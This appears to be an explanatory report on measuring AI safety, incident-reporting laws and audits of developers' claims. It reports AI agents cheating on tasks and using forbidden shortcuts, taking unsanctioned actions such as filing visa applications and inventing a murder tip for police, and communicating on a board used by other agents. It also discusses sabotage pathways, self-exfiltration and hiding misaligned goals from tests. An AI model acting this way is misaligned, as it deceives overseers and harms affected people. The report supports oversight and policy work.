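Each company designs the tests for its own system cards, so a customer can't use the cards to compare a GPT model with a Claude model. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives every model the same test. Some of its 12 hazard categories, such as hate and self-harm, resemble OpenAI's, while others, such as privacy, defamation and specialised advice, have no row in OpenAI's main table.

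MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden so that developers can't train their models to pass them, and it uses an automated judge to mark the responses. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts fit their categories or whether the judge's decisions are right. If the judge is less accurate on some hazards than on others, marking errors could make a model look weak on those hazards when it isn't.

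Each model receives an overall grade alongside its results for each hazard. In version 1.0, from December 2024, the grade depends mostly on how the model's rate of bad responses compares with that of a reference system. Models with the same grade can pose very different risks. Suppose there are 12 hazard categories of equal size, and the reference system responds badly to 1 per cent of prompts in each. A model that responds badly to 6 per cent of self-harm prompts and 0.5 per cent of prompts in every other category has an overall rate of just under 1 per cent. It would get much the same grade as the reference system despite failing six times as often on self-harm, and readers could see this only in the results for each hazard.

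A relative grade also can't show by itself whether models are getting safer. If MLCommons replaced the reference system with a safer one, a model's grade could fall even though its answers hadn't changed.

### The same model in another set-up

In most safety benchmarks, a model answers questions directly. Many products instead use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, divides up its tasks, or makes it check its own work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much scaffolds change safety scores, using six models and 60,112 scored responses. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data.

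Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

The table gives each model's average safety score when answering directly, and the change under each scaffold in percentage points.

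| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

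Gemini's average is not comparable with the others because it leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark with by far the lowest scores. Gringras had to discard Gemini's sycophancy results because the provider had served a different model. Leaving them out raises Gemini's average without changing its score on any other benchmark (a mix effect).

The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. With map-reduce, the truthfulness score fell by 19.3 points, while the score for handling harmful and harmless requests rose. The sycophancy score hardly changed on average (+0.4 points), but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8.

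Much of the fall in scores under map-reduce may come from the test format rather than less safe behaviour. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits up a question. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without options. Without options, scores were 4.8 points higher on the bias test, 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy test and 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these gaps don't show that the models became safer or less safe.

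Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration in which they deploy a model. The results would form a grid with a cell for every combination of model, set-up and benchmark. Six models, four set-ups and four benchmarks would make 96 cells. With 500 questions in each cell, a test could reliably detect only drops of about 5.8 points or more, so a full grid loses precision just as any other fine division does.

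One alternative to a breakdown by type of harm is a single composite score. Gringras estimated its reliability at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the composite could be nearly useless or very good, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

Gringras built the software that ran the experiment mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and discloses this as a conflict of interest. Without Opus, the average fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding does not depend on Opus.

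### What counts as a success or a failure

Even when a report scores each harm separately, a score can mislead if it combines different outcomes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In a June 2026 post, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

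The same results can produce different success rates depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 30. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those attempts (30 out of 60), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model would need easier tasks to reach 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, but could reach it on harder tasks if cheating counts as success.

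The right rule for counting attempts with cheating depends on the question. An employer who needs honest work should count them as failures. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which may be wrong because a model may cheat mostly when a task is too hard for it. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets past the test's own checks. If METR's readers have the numbers of honest successes, failures and attempts with cheating for each task length, they can apply whichever rule they need and see how often the model cheats, which is itself a safety result.

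An evaluation in the Astra card shows that the choice of what to count as success can reverse a ranking. OpenAI gave models very difficult security problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol used the shortcut successfully in 53 per cent of cases and solved the problem legitimately in 0.3 per cent. Astra never tried the shortcut and solved 1.3 per cent legitimately. GPT-5.6 Sol would seem far more capable if the shortcut counted as success, but Astra is slightly ahead on legitimate solutions and far ahead on respecting limits.

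The unit of counting matters too. In an August 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. The same data give several rates:

| Unit | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 of 122, or 8.2% | How likely is a run to go wrong? |
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs | 15.6 | How many such actions should an operator expect? |
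| Actions per affected run | 1.9 | How much happens once a run goes wrong? |

If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the first rate is about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The same method doesn't work for the second rate, because actions within one run are probably related. The totals don't show how the actions were spread across runs. Nine runs could have had one action each and the tenth run ten, or nine could have had two each and the tenth one.

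If a developer added a monitor that stopped every run after its first unsanctioned action, the count would fall from 19 actions to 10, a drop of 47 per cent. But the share of runs that went wrong would stay the same, because the monitor would limit the damage without making the agent less likely to misbehave. None of these rates accounts for how severe the actions were.

Different kinds of misbehaviour can also vary by different amounts between models. OpenAI tested whether agents that found a message board apparently used by other AI agents would communicate on it, and whether they would then take a specified unauthorised action. When they found the board, GPT-6 Astra communicated on it in 27 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 26 per cent. Astra never took the unauthorised action, but Sol did in 11 per cent of cases. If OpenAI had reported only "engagement with the board", the two models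 would have looked almost the same.

In a simulation with 50,319 coding tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Minor flags also fell overall, from 19.67 to 14.80 per cent of tasks. But minor flags for exfiltration (moving data out of where it belongs) increased. A security team would probably care more about that increase than about the larger falls in other categories.

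Separating outcomes can also show when a model avoids harm by getting less done. In the July card, OpenAI measured how often agents avoided overwriting users' work, and how often they did so while also completing the task correctly. An agent that did nothing would have a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting in 83 per cent of cases, down from 88 per cent for GPT-5.5, but each model did both in 44 per cent.

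A model that rarely gives bad answers may still pose a serious risk if those answers are very dangerous. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and reported separately what each model knows, how well it holds up under pressure, and how harmful its answers are. It splits harmfulness into how often the model complies with a dangerous request and how useful the answer would be to an attacker when it does. Readers can then distinguish a model that rarely complies but gives very dangerous answers from one that often complies but gives mildly harmful ones.

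Jin and colleagues found that when the models best at resisting pressure did comply, their answers were no less useful than those of other models. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but the severity of harmful answers did not fall. The study also separated the model's own refusals from requests silently dropped by the provider's filters. Dropped requests reached 78.6 per cent in one case. Counting both as refusals would attribute the filter's protection to the model and understate the risk to a customer who used the same model without the filter. The severity scores are useful mainly for ranking, because the automated judge scored harm 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than human experts did.

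## What do reporting rules require to be separated, and what reaches the public?

Developers write their own system cards, so they can rename, merge or drop harm categories between models. Incident-reporting laws could give outsiders more stable categories. The main laws in Europe and the United States divide incidents into types, but they mostly cover severe cases, and companies send the reports to officials rather than to the public.

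The table compares three laws with voluntary guidance that US federal agencies published in October 2026. RAISE is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Near misses | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Excluded | National regulators |
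| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, if someone dies or is injured; a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Deception only | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police |
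| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | As in California | DIGIT, a new state agency |
| US federal guidance: "control incident" | Significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's limits | None fixed | A category of their own | Two federal agencies, those affected, and the public "where appropriate" |

### Which harms each law counts

The EU definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, sorts incidents by type of harm. Death and serious harm to health are a single type, so a count by type would group a fatal overdose with a broken hip. A regulator should still be able to separate deaths from injuries, because their reporting deadlines differ. The definition has no separate type for financial loss or psychological harm. Breaches of fundamental rights, unlike the other types, have no minimum severity, so one discriminatory loan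 refusal could qualify.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts incidents mostly by cause. An incident qualifies if theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or loss of control of the model, kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evading control.

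Under these thresholds, a developer would not have to report that thieves had copied a model's weights if nobody was hurt. A $900 million fraud that a model ran by itself would fall below the property threshold. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide also doesn't clearly fit the reporting rules, unless it counts as loss of control of the model, which the law doesn't define.

Deception is the exception, because it can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. Developers must report that a model has deceived them to get around controls or monitoring if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

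New York first planned to count only incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version uses California's definition. The shared definition makes the two states' figures comparable, but adding them together would double-count incidents, since developers will often have to report the same one to both states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the source for the 72-hour deadline.

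The EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models, like the Act, sets shorter reporting deadlines for more severe incidents. CSIS found that all the US state bills it examined cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control. EU rules also cover risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and they apply to more models.

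Both state laws apply only to the largest models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and the state encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from AI agents, because that risk depends more on how much they can do unsupervised, where people use them and which tools they have. The paper also notes that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn of an incident, and it proposes extending reporting to other companies in the supply chain.

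### What California's yearly summary could hide

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The relevant section of the law, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, doesn't explicitly require the office to publish the report, although a report to legislators is likely to become public. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

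The section doesn't require a breakdown by kind of incident either. A fall in the total from nine incidents to six could therefore hide a rise in fatal losses of control from one to four, if all the other incidents were cases of deception in which nobody was hurt.

The office will have the information to avoid this. Its reporting form must include the date, a short description, whether the developer was using the model internally, and the reasons the incident qualifies. Those reasons should show which of the four kinds of incident it is. The law doesn't require the form to include how many people were hurt or how widely people used the model, so the office may not be able to calculate a rate.

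Keeping developers anonymous makes it harder to publish a separate count for each kind of incident. Few companies train models this large, and a fatal incident would probably have been in the news, so a table with "1" beside "loss of control" could identify the developer. The office might merge the rarest and most severe kinds to prevent this. It could instead publish all four counts without dates or descriptions, and accept that readers will sometimes guess the company.

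The office must also leave out of its yearly report anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. When a developer removes such information from its own published safety documents, it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The section on the yearly report doesn't require the office to do the same, so readers may not know whether the total leaves out any incidents.

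Incidents can also appear in the wrong year, because the summary covers those the office has reviewed since its last report. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. Even an accurate count of zero would leave out the many harms that fall below the thresholds.

California requires more openness before a model's release. Large developers must publish their safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of that model's catastrophic risk assessments. The public therefore learns more about the disasters a developer has considered than about incidents that have happened.

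### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the full term for the guidance's main category is "SI control incident".

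In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee them. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

A cybersecurity incident is an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause only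 a control incident.

A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, whereas in harm databases "near miss" means that someone was nearly harmed. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, that is a control near miss. If the agent gets out but does no damage, that is a control incident, although a harm database would record at most a near miss. Anyone combining the two sources would need to translate the labels first.

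NIST had used a simpler division five months earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second would have included both a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon and a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm, which need different safeguards. The October category separates out agents that exceed their limits, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm without breaking any limits set by its operator.

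### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

In October 2026 the US State Department confirmed that AI agents from Anthropic had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on its website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. Hoefer links this exercise to the visa applications. The link is plausible, but Anthropic's report did not name the agencies involved, so the company has not confirmed it.

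If he is right, the case meets most of the definition of a control incident. Anthropic had limited the task to a practice form, the model went beyond it, and neither Anthropic nor an attacker had told it to. Hoefer also thinks it looks like a control incident. It is unclear whether the actions were "significant", as the definition requires. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", and the agencies have left a common severity score for future work. A company that considered the applications insignificant could record a near miss or nothing.

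The department's systems were not compromised, so the case was not a conventional cyberattack. It might still fit the broad definition of a cybersecurity incident if submitting false applications broke the website's acceptable-use policy. None of the three laws would clearly have required a report, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign that the model had deceived Anthropic.

If an attacker had used a jailbreak to make the same model submit the same 20 forms, the State Department would have received identical applications, but the agencies would not count this as a control incident, because they treat actions directed by an attacker as instructed. They give the example of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The distinction is useful to engineers, because preventing a model from exceeding its task and preventing outsiders from hijacking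 it require different work. But a fall in control incidents wouldn't show that agents were causing less harm overall, because hijackings could have increased. The co-founder of a security company argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this exclusion is a blind spot for organisations that agents might harm.

It is also unclear how many incidents to count. The definition allows one incident to include several actions, so the 20 applications, 19 in August and one in May, could count as one incident, two if grouped by month, or 20. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on the partisan site PJ Media, dates the August applications to 2025, while Hoefer's account implies 2026, so the yearly totals are uncertain too. TechRadar's contributor counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions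 that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, but thought the true number was probably over 80.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows the limits of reporting deadlines. On 18 July, a Claude model being tested on websites invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

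California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. If the law had applied, the nine days Anthropic took after discovery would have met the deadline, and the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. Other companies have been slow too. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one. If a regulator recorded when each incident happened and when it was discovered, it could tell whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or from companies searching old logs more carefully.

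### A common format, and the case for counting near misses

The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, intended as a benchmark for different countries and industries. Sidhu and colleagues note that the framework uses the OECD's existing definition of an incident. The definition covers types of harm close to the EU's: injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The main difference is that the OECD doesn't require the harm to be serious.

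An analyst could therefore place most EU reports in the OECD's categories fairly easily. California's reports would be harder to convert, because a "loss of control" might have killed one person or injured hundreds, and harm from a catastrophic risk could be mainly to people or to property. The analyst would need the confidential description of each case to tell which.

Sidhu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase to standardize the contents of incident reports. Each report would give the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. A regulator could then count the same incidents by harm or by cause. The proposal includes near misses, whereas the OECD definition requires actual harm and would exclude the visa applications.

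GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI.

Near misses can reveal changes that deaths are too rare to show. If a type of incident causes two deaths one year and one the next, the fall could easily be chance. If the same failure also produces 200 near misses the first year and 100 the second, that is much better evidence of a real change. As with other incident counts, the comparison works only if companies record the same share of near misses in both years. The proportion of failures that end in harm must also stay the same, and near misses need their own column.

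### The argument for confidentiality

A candid incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to become evidence has a reason to write as little as possible.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the federal guidance doesn't mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. It suggests that companies put lawyers in charge of investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to preserve that protection. Those reports may contain information an outsider would want, such as the residual risk an operator has accepted, which it is supposed to record before restarting its agents after an incident.

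Experience in other industries partly supports the companies. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible for them. If the agency that collects voluntary reports can also impose fines, people may stop reporting. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguish continually sharing knowledge to prevent harm from formally notifying an authority.

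This is a good reason to protect the detailed accounts, but a much weaker reason to withhold the counts. An engineer's explanation of why a monitor failed can stay confidential while a regulator publishes how many incidents of each kind occurred, how many people they hurt and how much people used the systems. A plaintiff would learn little from these figures unless there were so few cases that a count identified the company.

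Confidentiality can also protect people other than the developer. Anthropic said it left the organisations' names out of its October report because some of them had asked it to. The State Department and the Philadelphia police later discussed their own cases publicly. Readers had to match those statements to Anthropic's unnamed examples, so it is hard to be sure that the practice form was a visa form. If Anthropic and the affected organisation had both used the same reference number for each incident, readers could have matched the accounts without Anthropic's report naming anyone.

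Companies still have an incentive to say little when reports are compulsory. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They also warn that openness will be unreliable without standards for what an incident report contains.

### What a federal system might replace

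After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". The statement didn't specify any penalties or means of enforcement, according to Axios, cited in TVN24's Polish news report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance in which they asked companies to meet their existing legal duties and then share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

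The task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents. Hoefer says its scope is wider than that of the agencies' guidance and includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If the new form has one box for all of these, its totals will be as hard to interpret as those from the child abuse form. To avoid this, the form would need separate boxes for control incidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse.

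NIST is moving towards such a division. In November 2026 it published a report with plans to update its main incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says one part would cover cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind the report also asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

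The administration also wants federal law to override state AI laws. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework to replace existing and future state rules. If Congress removed the state reporting duties and relied on voluntary guidance, companies could choose which incidents to report, and the number of reported incidents might fall only because fewer companies chose to report them.

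California's law lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it violates California law, even if the federal document is voluntary. But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If several large developers switched, the office might stop receiving their reports, and its yearly total could fall even if the number of incidents didn't. To keep readers from mistaking that for a real decline, the office would need to publish how many developers still report to it or get the missing cases from the federal government.

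## How can outsiders check a claimed reduction in risk?

A company can publish accurate figures and still be wrong that a harm has become rarer. Suppose the maker of a chatbot announces that severe harm fell by 60 per cent in a year, from 50 events to 20. In this invented case, the improvement disappears when an outsider asks for more detail:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
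| Severe events, as announced | 50 | 20 | −60% |
| Per million relevant conversations | 5.0 | 2.5 | −50% |
| With the second year's definition in both years | 3.0 | 2.5 | −17% |
| With an allowance for events the labeller missed | 3.75 | 4.17 | +11% |

The company had 10 million relevant conversations in the first year and 8 million in the second, so the rate of severe events fell by less than the count. It had also narrowed "severe" from any injury to injuries that need hospital treatment, and only 30 of the first year's 50 events met the new definition. It had also replaced its automatic labeller, which found 80 per cent of severe events, with one that found only 60 per cent. After adjusting for all three changes, the estimated rate rose by 11 per cent. With so few events, that rise could easily be due to chance, but the company has no evidence of a fall.

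### Six things to ask for

| What the company provides | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The count and exposure for each harm category | A total that fell because mild harms became rarer or people used the product differently |
| The definition of each category, with the date of every change | A fall that comes from a narrower definition |
| Old records relabelled under the new categories | A false trend where a category begins, ends or splits |
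| The rule for judging cases, with its error rate | A count that misses many real cases, or consists mostly of false alarms, as Amazon's training-data reports did |
| Results for the old and new models on the same test | A better score that comes from an easier test or a more lenient judge |
| A random sample of the underlying records | Mistakes in the other five items that the company hasn't noticed or mentioned |

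The first five items are the company's own statements. An outsider needs the records to find out whether they are true.

Some companies already provide parts of this list. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on changes to the company's safety policy since the previous edition. The section covers new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so readers can check whether a rating and its threshold changed at the same time.

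Anthropic rates four threats separately and has corrected one of its earlier ratings, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. Its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, rose from "very low" to "low". The corrected rating was for existing types of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised it after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Without that correction, readers would have compared later ratings with a baseline that Anthropic no longer believed.

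Outsiders need to check the rule for judging answers as well as the score. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. The company acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It recommends checking automatic graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the set-up so that others can repeat the test. It also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail a user in crisis, so outsiders need to know which answers count as safe.

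How much an outsider can check depends on what the records contain. If the record of an AI agent's run contains only the words "attack blocked", nobody can tell what the agent tried to do, what it had permission to do or what the monitoring software could see. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring records on whether they contain enough to reconstruct a decision. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1. None contained enough to replay a decision under changed conditions, such as different permissions. This is one researcher's exploratory result, but it shows how two evaluations could report the same success rate on very unequal evidence. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators may need records of the organisation, such as who approved a change to a safeguard.

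### Looking for severe cases labelled as mild

Suppose an auditor wants to check the company's count of 20 severe events in the second year. The company also recorded 100,000 events as mild. The auditor reads a random sample of 300 of these and finds no severe ones.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of severe events is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. One per cent of 100,000 is 1,000, so as many as 1,000 severe events could be missing from the company's count of 20. The true number could therefore be about 50 times the published one, even though the audit found nothing wrong.

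If K severe events are hidden among N records, the chance that a random sample of n records misses all of them is approximately:

(1 − n/N)ᴷ

To rule out 20 hidden events, which would double the published count, the auditor would have to read about 14,000 records without finding any. At ten minutes per record, that would take more than 2,300 hours.

Auditors are more likely to find severe events if they sample the conversations where those events are most likely. Suppose 40 severe events are hidden in the log, 36 of them in 2,000 conversations that mention injury, illness or self-harm. A random sample of 300 conversations from the whole log has only an 11 per cent chance of including any of the 40. If the auditor draws all 300 at random from those 2,000, the chance is over 99 per cent.

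The targeted sample is much better at showing that a company's count is wrong. It can't show that the count is right, because it provides no evidence about the other 98,000 records. For that, the auditor has to cover the whole log, which is easier after dividing it into groups, or strata:

| Group | Events | Check | Upper bound on hidden severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions injury, illness or self-harm | 2,000 | Auditor reads 300 and finds none | 20 |
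| Billing errors | 90,000 | Program compares every one with payment records | 0 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | Auditor reads 300 and finds none | 80 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 read | 100 |

If the auditor had instead read 600 records chosen at random from the whole log, the upper bound would have been 500. Most of the improvement comes from the billing errors, which a program can check without anyone reading them. If the payment records are incomplete, or if a wrong bill caused someone to lose their home, the zero in the table is wrong.

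An auditor who samples some groups more heavily must also weight the results. If a sample of 300 from the first group contains five severe events, the estimate for that group is about 33. Applying the same rate to the whole log would give almost 1,700, which is far too high.

### When the search misses a set of records

Software can search far more records than people can read, but it will miss incidents if the company leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by the end of July the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered that it had overlooked a set in which the model also had internet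 access. That set included a fourth incident, from January.

The fourth incident was apparently not among the 141,000 transcripts, so reading more of them would not have uncovered it. Before drawing a sample, an auditor has to ask how the company assembled its records. In this case, preparing the records for an outsider was enough to reveal the gap.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

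Finding all four is fairly weak evidence that the scan misses little. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also already knew about these four, and they may have been unusually alike because they came from tests built by the same outside partner. An auditor could measure the miss rate better by planting realistic fake cases in the records. If the scan found all of 60 planted cases, the upper bound on its miss rate for cases like those would be 5 per cent.

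### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions and gathered more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed as a result.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, shows what an outsider can do when a company argues its case one danger at a time. Anthropic's report was about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company described eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research and the model copying itself out of the company's control. It argued that each contributed little to the overall risk. METR judged the reasoning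 and the conclusion separately:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Five of the pathways each contribute little risk | Sufficient | Agree |
| Poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and sabotage of government decisions each contribute little risk | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
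| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |

A reader who saw only the first row's conclusion would know that METR agreed but miss the doubts in the other rows. The doubt in the last row affects every pathway, because Anthropic used that claim as a general argument against sabotage of any kind. Findings on the eight pathways aren't independent if they rest on the same evidence.

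METR had two main objections. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, since Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR's smaller complaint was that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim. METR still agreed with Anthropic overall, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

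METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic said four of the redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR considered all five reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

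Anthropic's private answers influenced METR's review more than the redacted passages did. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. People had then checked that the unscanned tasks looked no more worrying than the rest, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage and thought that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This information, which a reader could not have got from the published score alone, made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage covertly, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

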